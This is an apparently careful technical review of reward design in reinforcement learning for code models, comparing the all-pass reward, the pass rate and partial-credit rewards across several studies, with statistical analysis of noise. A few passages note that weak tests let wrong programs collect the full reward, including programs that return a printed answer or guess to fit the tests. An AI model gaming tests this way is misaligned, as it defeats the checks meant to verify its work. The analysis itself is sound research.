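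Copying the two-entry test instead makes the reward little more than a check on whether a program runs, because every program that runs passes that test. A, B and E get GRPO advantages of +0.62, +0.58 and +0.53, and D gets −1.73.

The all-pass reward is the same in all three suites, because multiplying by another copy of a 0 or a 1 changes nothing.

Real test suites rarely contain exact copies, but many of their tests catch the same mistakes. According to *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, the machine-generated tests in the *CodeContests+* collection (2025), roughly 100 per problem, are so similar that they limit what reinforcement learning can achieve.

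Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*. For each contest problem, they made a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, marked a 1 wherever a program failed a test, and computed the table's rank. The rank is the largest number of tests whose columns are independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. It averaged about 11 over their 877 problems, and was below 20 for most and close to 30 for some. The ranks for a language model's mistakes could be different, because these figures come from people's C++ submissions and exclude problems with a rank below 5 and programs that failed more than 80% of the tests.

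A set of independent tests as large as the rank rejects every wrong program in the table. A program that passed all of them would also pass the remaining tests, because its results on those would be weighted sums of zeros. Dropping the remaining tests therefore leaves the all-pass reward unchanged for these programs, but it can change the pass rate. In an example from the same paper, one wrong program fails tests 1 and 3, two others fail tests 2 and 3, and a fourth fails only test 4. Test 3 is redundant because its column is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2. With all four tests, the first three programs have a pass rate of 50% and the fourth has 75%. Without test 3, all four have a pass rate of 67%.

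### A stricter standard, or a looser one

Copying an existing test doesn't affect the all-pass reward, but adding a new test can lower the chance of a full pass and can never raise it, because a program must still pass all the earlier tests. If a model passed each test 99% of the time, independently of the rest, it would pass a suite of 6 tests 94% of the time and a suite of 104 tests 35% of the time. For 1,440 tests, the chance would be about one in two million. Real results are far from independent, since a correct program passes any number of tests unless one of the tests is wrong. So as a suite grows, the chance of a full pass falls toward the share of programs that are correct. The pass rate can move in either direction, rising when the new tests are easy and falling when they are hard.

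When test suites vary across a training set, an all-pass reward of 1 is stronger evidence of a correct program on some problems than on others. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) defines this reward for an "assumed ideal" suite, but with a small or weak suite, wrong programs can also get the full reward.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, measured how often this happens. They had language models write programs for 1,253 contest problems and compared the verdicts of their own tests with the official ones. They measured the tests' precision, which is the share of passing programs that are correct, and recall, which is the share of correct programs that pass. They started with about ten short inputs per problem written directly by a language model, then added inputs from random generators, and finally added inputs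 meant to break typical flawed solutions.

| Tests | Precision, 7B model | Recall, 7B model | Precision on the hardest problems, 7B model | Precision, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short inputs written by a model | 42.4% | 92.3% | 8.0% | 80.9% |
| Plus random generators | 64.7% | 92.0% | 47.7% | 91.2% |
| Plus inputs that target flawed solutions | 79.2% | 91.7% | 55.9% | 93.2% |

With only the short inputs, most of the passing programs from the 7B model, Qwen2.5-Coder, were wrong, and on the hardest problems more than nine in ten were. A smaller share of GPT-4o's passing programs were wrong on the same tests, partly because more of its programs were correct to begin with. Weak test suites are therefore most misleading when a model writes few correct programs for a problem.

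The number and kind of tests both change from row to row in the table, so it doesn't separate their effects. An example from He and colleagues suggests that kind matters a good deal. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that walks each path separately can pass any number of tests with random trees, because they are shallow, but a single test with a long chain of nodes makes it time out. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) compared training on 16 newly generated tests per problem with training on 16 of the original ones. The new tests gave more sustained improvement on medium and hard problems. The same team dropped problems whose only public test was printed in the question, since a program could pass by returning the printed answer.

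Even good generated tests miss many wrong programs. Luo and colleagues tried several test-generation methods on their selected wrong programs, which cover many different mistakes. With the best method, *HARDTESTGEN* with Claude 4 generating the tests, 37% of the wrong programs still passed.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with the all-pass reward on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own:

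| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with the *HARDTESTGEN* tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with the weaker tests left pass@1 slightly below its starting point. The evaluation had only 105 problems, so each pass@1 difference is one or two problems, but the gain in pass@10 is larger. *CodeContests+* reports that better tests also helped a 32-billion-parameter model, with a reward of +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise.

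### The cost of running every test

The all-pass reward is cheaper to compute, because the tester can stop at a program's first failure. A pass rate or a list of per-test rewards requires every result. If a program fails F of K tests and the tests come in random order, the tester reaches the first failure after (K + 1)/(F + 1) tests on average. For a suite of 100 tests:

| Tests the program fails | Average runs, stopping at the first failure | Runs for the pass rate |
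|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

The saving is largest for bad programs and disappears for correct ones, so it shrinks as the model improves.

Programs that never finish take the most processor time to test. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a pass-rate reward that runs each test separately, with a limit of 10 seconds per run. This is practical for the small problems in that study. On a suite of 100 tests, an infinite loop would use 1,000 seconds of processor time, compared with 10 seconds if the tester stopped after the first timeout.

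Most tests are quick. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that many of the 1,000 problems in a training set had a median running time below one second. The slow tests were disproportionately those added to expose inefficient programs. A trainer who uses the all-pass reward can run the quick tests first and run the slow ones only on programs that pass those. The pass rate requires running every test, so the order doesn't affect the total running time.

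Wang and colleagues sampled ten programs for each of 32 problems at every training step. At 104 tests per problem, running every test on every program takes about 33,000 test runs per step, or more when the model gets several attempts. They report that their partial-credit reward adds 0.10 seconds per step, less than 0.02% of the training time. That figure covers only the arithmetic on the test results, so it leaves out the time an all-pass trainer could save by stopping at a program's first failed test. Still, if 0.10 seconds is less than 0.02% of a step, each step must take more than eight minutes, most of it spent generating programs and updating the model. With enough processors running tests in parallel, the extra runs may not slow training much.

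### Credit up to the first failure

The reward that Fu and colleagues use in *RefineRL* gives partial credit and still allows early stopping. If a program passes k tests before its first failure, out of K in total, then

reward = (k/K)²

The reward is the square of the fraction of tests passed, which gives 1 for a full pass. With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 and passing the last adds 0.19, so most of the reward comes from the later tests. Fu and colleagues chose the square to discourage programs that pass only the early tests.

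They compared this reward with the all-pass reward and with the unsquared share, k/K, on the same training data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two editions of LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems. "With refinement" means the model could rewrite its program up to 16 times, using feedback from the public tests.

| Qwen3-4B-2507 | v5 | v6 | v5 with refinement | v6 with refinement |
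|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7 | 55.2 | 71.3 | 62.1 |
| All-pass | 64.2 | 55.4 | 70.6 | 61.4 |
| k/K | 68.2 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| (k/K)² | 70.4 | 61.6 | 76.0 | 67.8 |

Partial credit accounts for most of the gain. The unsquared share, k/K, beats the all-pass reward by 3.5 to 4.5 points, and squaring it adds another 1.7 to 2.8. With refinement, the model trained on the all-pass reward did slightly worse than the untrained one. The scores are averages over 16 evaluation runs, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The comparison also doesn't include the ordinary pass rate, since k/K ignores every test after the first failure.

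Ignoring those tests makes the reward depend on the order of the tests. In the original order, with the million-entry test last, B passes four of the five tests before failing and gets (4/5)² = 0.64, while E fails the first test and gets 0. In the reverse order, B fails the first test and gets 0, while E passes three tests before failing and gets (3/5)² = 0.36. Averaged over all orders, B gets 0.24 and E gets 0.08, far below their pass rates of 0.80 and 0.60.

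This reward would have a clear meaning if the tests ran from easy to hard, because k would show how far a program got through increasingly difficult tests. Contest suites tend to be partly ordered this way, since they start with a few simple public examples. But Fu and colleagues give no rule for ordering the tests. They kept all tests shorter than 512 tokens and added up to eight others at random. If the order is arbitrary, some of the differences in reward between programs are arbitrary too.

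### Fifteen tests per problem

A trainer can also avoid very large suites by running only some of the tests. The best-known example is DeepCoder-14B-Preview, an open model that Luo, Tan and colleagues released in 2025. The team trained it on about 24,000 problems whose official solutions passed every test. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the team also removed problems with fewer than five tests. The model got a reward only if its program passed the 15 most challenging tests within a time limit of 6 to 12 seconds. According to the summary, the team judged how challenging a test was by the length of its input.

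This rule leaves every problem with 5 to 15 tests, assuming that problems with fewer than 15 kept them all. Wang and colleagues drew their 7,436 problems from the DeepCoder data, so their figures show roughly how much the rule cuts. The average suite shrinks from 104 tests to 15, and the largest from 1,440 to 15. Each program now runs on at most 15 tests, and the standard for a full pass varies much less from problem to problem.

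DeepCoder's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6%, but the effect of the 15 tests is unknown because the training method also changed in several other ways. The model's documentation, Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, lists longer answers and a filter on problem difficulty among these changes.

Long inputs help catch slow programs, but sometimes only a short input exposes an incorrect algorithm. If a trainer kept only the longest of the five tests in the running example, the million-entry list, program B would fail, but program E would get the full reward even though it always multiplies the two smallest numbers.

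## Does rewarding the pass rate produce better programmers than requiring every test to pass?

A team can isolate the effect of the reward by training two copies of one model on the same problems with the same settings. One copy's reward is its pass rate, and the other copy gets a reward only when its program passes every test. The team then compares the two copies on new problems, counting only programs that pass every test.

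Li and colleagues compared the two rewards four times in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, and the pass rate had no clear advantage in any of the comparisons. Other teams have found it a few points better or worse, but most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Four pairs of training runs

Li and colleagues used three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B generate long reasoning before they answer, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not. The researchers trained all three with GRPO and also trained the DeepSeek model with RLOO, which makes four pairs of runs.

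The training set had 3,521 problems, 2,641 from LeetCodeDataset and 880 from LiveCodeBench. At each of 768 steps, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, so a run produced about 786,000 programs and went through the training set about 14 times. The team kept the learning rate constant and left out two common extras, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a bonus for varied output.

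The test set had 403 other problems, 228 from LeetCodeDataset and 175 from LiveCodeBench, and each trained model wrote 16 programs for each one. The results, in percent, were:

| Model and method | pass@1, all-pass | pass@1, pass rate | Gap | pass@16, all-pass | pass@16, pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | +0.3 | 57.6 | 55.6 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | −0.2 | 58.8 | 57.1 | −1.7 |
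| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | −2.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | −0.1 | 30.5 | 28.8 | −1.7 |

The two rewards produce nearly the same pass@1 in three of the four pairs, and the all-pass reward scores 2.2 points higher in the fourth. On pass@16, the all-pass reward scores higher in all four pairs. Each model wrote exactly 16 programs per problem, so pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one program passed every test. In three of the four pairs, the pass-rate model solved fewer problems but was more reliable on the ones it solved. For the DeepSeek model under GRPO, 74% of the pass-rate model's programs for the problems it solved passed every test, compared with 70% for the all-pass model.

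Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster at first when rewarded for the pass rate, but the all-pass run caught up. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight and switching from the pass rate to the all-pass reward during training. Neither variant clearly beat using the all-pass reward throughout.

The two DeepSeek models trained with GRPO, one rewarded for its pass rate and the other only for passing every test, solved nearly the same training problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one sampled program passes every test. Both models solved 2,650 problems and both failed 774, so they agreed on 97%. Of the other 97 problems, one model solved 52 and the other solved 45. Partial credit did not make a new class of problems solvable.

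That 97% agreement is less striking than it sounds, because both models started from the same point and could solve most of the problems. Two runs with the same reward but different random seeds would also agree on most problems, perhaps on just as many. Li and colleagues don't report that comparison, so we can't tell from the 97% how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the reward.

### How large a gap could be luck?

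A gap between two test scores can come from the choice of test problems or from the particular programs that each model happened to write. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Across many tests and pairs of models, Wang found a rule of thumb for their combined effect. If two models each give one answer to the same N questions and are right about a share p of the time, the standard error of the gap between them is roughly

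√( p × (1 − p) / N )

With p = 0.46 and N = 403, that is 2.5 points. The rule assumes that both models answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that this helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. An unusually hard test set therefore lowers both scores, and comparing the models question by question removes this shared effect.

Li and colleagues averaged 16 programs per problem, which cuts prediction noise to a quarter of what it would be with one program but leaves data noise unchanged. The benefit therefore depends on the relative size of the two. Wang found that data noise was typically less than half of prediction noise between finished models on a mathematics test, and about a sixth of it between two training runs from one checkpoint on a software-repair test. With ratios in that range, the standard error of a pass@1 gap in Li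 and colleagues' table is between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

By the usual convention, a gap should be about twice its standard error, here 1.4 to 2.4 points, to rule out chance. The gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points are far smaller, and Qwen3-4B's gap of 2.2 points is borderline.

The pass@16 results allow a more direct estimate, because Li and colleagues counted the test problems on which the two DeepSeek models trained with GRPO disagreed. Both models solved 216 problems and neither solved 164. The all-pass model alone solved 15, and the pass-rate model alone solved 8. (The all-pass model's total is therefore 231, one fewer than the 57.6% in the table implies.) If the rewards were equally good, each of the 23 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 would occur 21% of the time. The standard error of the difference in pass@16 is about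 √23/403, or 1.2 points.

If the other pairs disagree about as often, none of the four pass@16 gaps reaches twice its standard error, although Qwen3-4B's 2.3-point gap comes close. All four gaps favor the all-pass reward, which is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Still, if the two rewards worked equally well, four independent comparisons would all favor the same reward one time in eight, and these four are not independent because they share test problems.

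None of this accounts for luck in training. A different random seed changes which programs the model samples, and so what it learns. Li and colleagues report one run for each reward in each pair. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives an idea of how much results vary between seeds, since it repeated each reinforcement learning run with three. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, the standard deviation of pass@1 was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and about 0.5 or less for 32-billion-parameter models.

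The standard deviation of the gap between two single runs is √2 times that of one run. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 1.0 to 1.4 points, and adding data noise raises the gap's standard error to between 1.1 and 1.8 points. Qwen3-4B's gap of 2.2 points is then 1.2 to 2 standard errors, so even the largest pass@1 gap in the table could be due to chance.

More runs would settle it. The number of runs needed per reward to detect a true gap Δ four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, is

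n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* measured a σ of about 5 points in its own training runs, and with that much variation a 2-point gain takes about 99 runs per reward. With σ at 1 point, four runs would do.

Across the four pairs, pass@1 averages 0.55 points lower with the pass-rate reward than with the all-pass reward. This is good evidence against a true gain of more than a point or two from the pass rate in this setting, but it doesn't establish that the all-pass reward is better.

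### A result in favor of the pass rate

*Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers, at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, trained an 8-billion-parameter model and compared a "soft" reward, equal to the pass rate, with a "hard" reward, which was positive if the program passed every test and negative otherwise. After 100 steps, the model trained with the soft reward scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench V5, compared with 59.2% for the model trained with the hard reward.

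This gap could also be due to chance. The LiveCodeBench V5 scores in *Klear-Reasoner* are consistent with a set of 279 problems, so 1.8 points amounts to five problems. If the scores average four to eight programs per problem, as other scores in the paper do, Wang's rule and ratios give a standard error of 1.1 to 1.9 points, not counting random variation in training.

Su and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence, that the average reward during training was consistently higher with the pass rate. This proves nothing. A program's pass rate can never be lower than its all-pass reward, so switching from one to the other raises the average even if the model writes exactly the same programs. The four programs A to D from the largest-product problem show by how much:

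| Reward | A | B | C | D | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| All-pass, 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| All-pass, 1 or −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.50 | 0.87 |

Su and colleagues also report that the pass rate varied less, which they expect to make training more stable. The last column shows the same effect, again with no change in the programs. Part of the effect comes from scale, which GRPO divides out. A fair comparison of learning would score both runs by the same rule, such as the share of programs that pass every test.

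### What could explain the disagreement?

Chance alone might account for it, but the experiments also differ in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Three released models | Qwen3-8B-Base, fine-tuned on worked solutions |
| Training problems | 3,521 | About 18,000, with at least 16 tests each |
| Programs per step | 64 × 16 = 1,024 | 128 × 8 = 1,024 |
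| Steps | 768 | 100 |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 4 |
| All-pass reward for a failure | 0 | Negative |
| pass@1 gap | −2.2 to +0.3 | +1.8 |

The training problems, programs per step and updates per batch given for Su and colleagues come from the recipe for their final model. They compared the rewards in a smaller experiment, which may have used different settings.

Training length is the most likely explanation. If the settings match, both teams' models wrote 1,024 programs per step, so Su and colleagues sampled about an eighth as many programs as Li and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' GRPO runs with the DeepSeek model, rewarding the pass rate also led early in training. A comparison that stops at step 100 could show a lead that would later disappear.

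The negative reward for failures can't be a direct cause, because GRPO gives the same advantages for rewards of 1 and −1 as for 1 and 0.

The final Klear-Reasoner recipe includes a second training term that could matter more. It directly raises the probability of every correct program in a group. If the comparison of rewards also used this term, the pass-rate run combined two signals, with the pass rate ranking the failures and the extra term favoring full passes. Li and colleagues' pass-rate runs did not use such a term.

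Results from the French company Mistral fit the idea of an early lead that fades. *Magistral* (2025) describes a test on a 24-billion-parameter model over 250 steps. Mistral discards silent groups, and with the pass rate it discarded only a third as much data, which made training faster. But the model ended 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than the one trained with the all-pass reward. Mistral's smaller released model trained on 2,048 answers per step. If the test did the same, it used about 512,000 answers, between Su and colleagues' 102,000 and Li and colleagues' 786,000. The trend across these three experiments is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence because there are only three and they used different models.

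Mistral also noticed that the model's answers lengthened more slowly when it was rewarded for the pass rate. *Magistral* identifies longer answers as the main source of improvement during reinforcement learning. A model that gets most of its reward for a quick, nearly correct program gains less by continuing to check edge cases. If this is why the all-pass reward eventually catches up, Su and colleagues' short run, with answers capped at 16,000 tokens, gave it little chance to do so. No experiment has tested this explanation.

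In *Beyond Binary*, Wang and colleagues also compared the two rewards on Qwen3-8B, with up to four attempts allowed per problem. Under the all-pass reward, 60% to 70% of the groups were silent. Training on the plain pass rate reduced that share substantially, but the resulting model scored lower on LiveCodeBench (29.6% against 30.5%) and on problems from the contest site Codeforces (29.4% against 31.6%). The two runs differed in more than the reward, because the pass-rate run scored each attempt separately, while the all-pass run gave one score to the whole series of attempts.

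The strongest evidence for partial credit comes from Fu and colleagues. When the model had no chance to refine its programs, the k/K reward beat the all-pass reward by at least 4 points on both editions of LiveCodeBench. The editions have only 167 and 175 problems, but the lead is still more than twice the standard error, which is 1.1 to 1.9 points by the same estimate as before. A stepwise reward for partial success also beat all-pass in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, across several sets of training tests.

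Fu and colleagues trained their model to repair its own programs, and many of the training prompts contained an earlier failed attempt. When the prompt didn't say what was wrong, the model rarely managed a correction, and few programs in a group earned much more than the rest. An all-pass reward provides little training signal in that setting. Training with it barely improved on the untrained model, so partial credit needed only a small gain to do better. Li and colleagues' models, by contrast, got regular feedback from full passes, since by the end of training they could solve more than three quarters of their training problems within 16 tries.

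### What counts as generalization in these studies

Programmers should be able to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar problems, but these studies mostly test whether a model can solve newer problems of the same kind. Li and colleagues trained on LiveCodeBench problems released up to January 4, 2025, and tested on later ones. For LeetCodeDataset, the cutoff was August 4, 2024.

LiveCodeBench takes some of its problems from LeetCode contests, and its training portion extends five months past the LeetCodeDataset cutoff. Some of the 228 LeetCode test problems may therefore have been in the training set as LiveCodeBench problems, and the paper describes no check for duplicates. Su and colleagues, by contrast, removed training problems that shared a run of nine words or word pieces with a test problem. Any overlap would raise both models' scores without obviously favoring either reward,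 but it could make the models look more alike than they are.

A harder test is a different kind of programming. Wang and colleagues trained on contest problems and also tested on BigCodeBench, where programs have to call a variety of software libraries, and on HumanEval Plus, a set of short functions with extra tests:

| Test set | All-pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Plus | 91.2% | 91.7% |
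| BigCodeBench, full | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| BigCodeBench, hard problems | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| LiveCodeBench V6 | 30.5% | 29.6% |
| Codeforces problems | 31.6% | 29.4% |

Rewarding the pass rate gives slightly better results on two sets and worse ones on three. This is not evidence that partial credit teaches either more general or narrower skills.

Learning to program can also improve reasoning outside programming. In *Magistral*, training a 24-billion-parameter model only on code raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 32.2% to 49.7%. Fu and colleagues' model, also trained only on code, improved from 84.4% to 87.9%. It is unclear whether the choice of reward affects this transfer. Fu and colleagues compared their rewards only on programming, and Mistral tested both rewards on AIME but reports the size of the difference only for LiveCodeBench.

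### Why more feedback did not help

Li and colleagues then asked why a much more detailed reward brought no lasting gain. One possibility was that the tests in a suite nearly always pass or fail together, which would make the pass rate hardly different from the all-pass reward.

The DeepSeek model's training data ruled this out. Leaving aside silent groups, 77.5% of groups contained three or more different pass rates, and 47.2% of all rewards lay strictly between 0 and 1. The pass rate did tell many failed programs apart. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the *direction* of the updates, using a probe that works as follows:

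1. Take an early checkpoint from the DeepSeek model's GRPO run with the pass rate, and pick problems for which none of the 16 sampled programs is a full pass.
2. Have a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write solutions until one passes every test. This is the reference solution. It plays no part in the real training.
3. Make one small update from the 16 failed programs, using their pass-rate advantages.
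4. Measure how much the update changed the log-probability of the reference solution.

In symbols, the change is

Δ = log π′(reference | problem) − log π(reference | problem)

where π′ is the model after the update and π the model before it. A positive Δ means that the update made this correct solution more likely. With the all-pass reward Δ is exactly zero, since the group is silent.

DeepSeek-R1 found a reference solution for 392 problems. On these problems, the values of Δ from the pass-rate updates clustered tightly around zero. The failed programs received different rewards, but learning from those differences barely moved the model toward the correct solution. For comparison, Li and colleagues added a reworded version of the reference to each group and gave it a reward of 1. The update then noticeably raised the reference's probability under both rewards.

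A short calculation shows what a value near zero means. For a small step, the change is approximately

Δ ≈ η × Σ A(i) × c(i)

where A(i) is the advantage of program i and c(i) measures how much making program i more likely also makes the reference more likely. The advantages in a group add up to zero. The sum is therefore N times the covariance between advantage and closeness to the reference. If Δ is near zero, then either programs with higher pass rates were no closer to the reference than the others, or all the programs were about equally close.

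Li and colleagues also updated the model on one program at a time, for 20 randomly chosen problems. Within a group, some programs raised the probability of the reference and others lowered it, which Li and colleagues describe as a gradient conflict. Any method that subtracts the group mean can produce these opposing effects, whatever the reward, because it gives some programs negative advantages. If one of those programs resembles the reference, updating on it lowers the reference's probability too. The problem is that the effects nearly cancel, whereas a useful reward would have a clearly positive net effect on the reference's probability.

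### How far the probe can be trusted

The probe follows one correct solution per problem, written by DeepSeek-R1, but a programming problem usually has many, and pass@1 depends on their total probability. An update could make a different correct program more likely without changing the probability of DeepSeek-R1's. This is a concern because DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than the 7-billion-parameter model, which may not naturally write the same solution.

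The contrast with the added solution is also generous. The added solution is a reworded version of the reference, so the update doesn't include the reference's exact text, but the two programs have the same logic and probably share much of their code. Under the all-pass reward, the added program is the only full pass among 17, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +4 and the other 16 get −0.25 each. Such a strong push toward a near-copy of the reference is almost certain to make the reference more likely. This confirms that the measurement works, but it doesn't show how much progress a good partial-credit reward could make when the answer isn't supplied.

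Li and colleagues ran the probe on a checkpoint from early training, when the pass rate was ahead of the all-pass reward. If the pass rate's updates showed no progress at that stage, its lead must have another explanation. It may have come from groups that did contain a full pass, where the pass rate also ranks the failures, or from gains too small to see in one step that add up over many. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single step can miss such gains.

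Even if we accept the probe's result, it explains why rewarding the pass rate doesn't help, but not why it would do harm. The all-pass reward makes no progress on these groups, so the pass-rate reward's near-zero progress is no worse. Explaining the lower pass@16 scores would require more, such as evidence that useless updates disturb what the model has learned from other problems.

A more direct test would update the model on groups without a full pass, sample many new programs for the same problems, and count the full passes. This would cover every correct solution at once. But detecting a rise from one full pass in a thousand programs to two would take many thousands of samples.

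### Fixable programs and dead ends

Li and colleagues argue that the cancellation occurs because a high pass rate often rewards the wrong approach. In one of their problems, a program receives a grid of whole numbers and must return, for each cell, the product of all the *other* cells, modulo 12,345 (the remainder after division by 12,345). One program multiplied all the cells together and divided the product by each cell in turn. The arithmetic is correct, and the program passed 84% of the tests, but it ran out of time on large grids because the product grows with every cell.

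Another program in the same group had a logical error and a lower pass rate, but Li and colleagues considered it closer to a solution and a more useful starting point than the slow program. Rewarding the pass rate made the model more likely to generate the slow program and less likely to generate the other one.

The slow program is hard to fix. Taking remainders along the way would keep the product small but break the division step, because division modulo 12,345 isn't always possible. A fast solution avoids division, for instance by multiplying the product of the cells before each position by the product of those after it. The slow program's 84% score also depends on the test setup. Li and colleagues allowed at least 10 seconds per problem, and a stricter limit or more large grids would have lowered the score.

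To find out how common such cases are, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the reference for the same 392 problems and sort the failures by cause. They counted a program as helpful if it needed only a small repair, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, a guess fitted to the tests or an inefficient method.

Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both dead ends and fixable programs. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best dead end had a higher pass rate than the best fixable program. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one dead end had a positive advantage while at least one fixable program had a negative one, so the update pushed the model toward the dead end and away from the fixable program.

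These labels are the opinion of a language model, and the judge could see each program's pass rate, which might have swayed it. Li and colleagues checked by changing the instructions and by bringing in a second judge, GPT-5.4. Some of the results were:

| Judge and instructions | Mixed groups | Best dead end scores higher | Opposed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 318 | 36.5% | 57.4% |
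| DeepSeek-R1, pass rate hidden | 270 | 37.4% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, strict definition of a dead end | 211 | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4, original | 212 | 28.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4, pass rate hidden | 215 | 34.4% | 26.6% |

The share of mixed groups in which a dead end ranks highest is fairly stable, between 29% and 37% in all the versions they tried. The share with opposed updates varies more. The 57.4% is the highest result, and most versions fall between 21% and 27%.

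Neither percentage shows by itself that the pass rate is a bad guide. If pass rates had nothing to do with the labels, and each program were equally likely to land above or below its group's mean, a group with two fixable programs and fourteen dead ends would still contain an opposed pair about 75% of the time, because there are so many chances for one. With the original judge, 71% of the mixed groups had one. How to interpret the 36.5% depends on how many of the failed programs were dead ends. If a third were, a random ranking would put one on top about a third of the time, but if half were, 36.5% would mean that the pass rate does favor fixable programs. Li and colleagues don't report how many programs fell into each class.

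The labels also describe how someone who knows the answer could repair a program, whereas the model learns by sampling again with slightly changed probabilities. It might move from a slow program to a fast one more easily than a reviewer would expect, or keep repeating a bug that needs only a one-line fix. Tracing which kinds of failed program came before the first full pass on each problem during training would test the labels against what the model later wrote.

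## Does partial credit help on problems the model cannot yet solve?

Partial credit can help a model learn to solve problems it has never solved, if the trainer later switches to the all-pass reward. In the clearest case, a model went from no full passes to nearly 100% on one family of puzzles. The same two-stage schedule made no difference on ordinary contest problems.

The case for partial credit is strongest on unsolved problems, because groups with no full pass provide no learning signal under the all-pass reward. *What Broke & Why* reports an extreme example from one of its runs, which used a task far beyond the model's ability and scored each attempt as pass or fail. The reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, so no group provided a learning signal.

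### From no full passes to nearly all

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of programming problems built to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before. Some of the problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colored symbols. A program can remove the symbol at the front of the tape and branch on its color, or add a symbol at the end. The researchers invented a text language for these programs, so no model had been trained on it.

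In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept a tape if it contains a certain sequence, such as blue-red-red-red, and reject it otherwise. The 742 training problems and 100 test problems differ only in the sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them before training, even with 128 attempts at each.

One of the model's failed programs accepted only tapes that *began* with blue-red-red-red, and it omitted a keyword the language requires. After training, its program for the same problem kept reading when a match broke off and went back to the right point in the sequence.

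Sun and colleagues trained the model in three ways:

| Reward | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|
| All-pass throughout | No progress |
| Pass rate throughout | Under 0.01%, with the pass rate itself leveling off after about 100 steps |
| Pass rate first, then all-pass | Under 1% for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Each result comes from a single training curve, but a jump this large is very unlikely to be luck. A 14-billion-parameter model from a different family, Nemotron, made a similar jump on HAS.

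The 450 flat steps make sense given how rare full passes were. Each step used 48 problems with 16 programs each, so most groups contained none:

| Chance that a program is a full pass | Share of groups with a full pass | Such groups per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% | 0.008 (one every 130 steps) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.08 (one every 13 steps) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 7 |

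The pass-rate stage therefore only has to move the model a row or two down this table, after which the all-pass reward can teach it to solve the puzzles. The model's initial full-pass rate may also have been above zero. If it wrote 128 programs for each of the 100 test problems, finding no full pass among 12,800 programs is compatible with any average rate below about 1 in 4,000.

The sudden jump doesn't depend on partial credit. Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, using only the all-pass reward. The model could already solve a few of the easiest problems. Its full-pass rate stayed flat for a long time, then jumped to about 70% near step 200. On another Manufactoria family, REGEX, the model occasionally succeeded from the start. Training there with the pass-rate reward for 100 steps and then the all-pass reward gave faster and steadier progress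 than using the all-pass reward alone.

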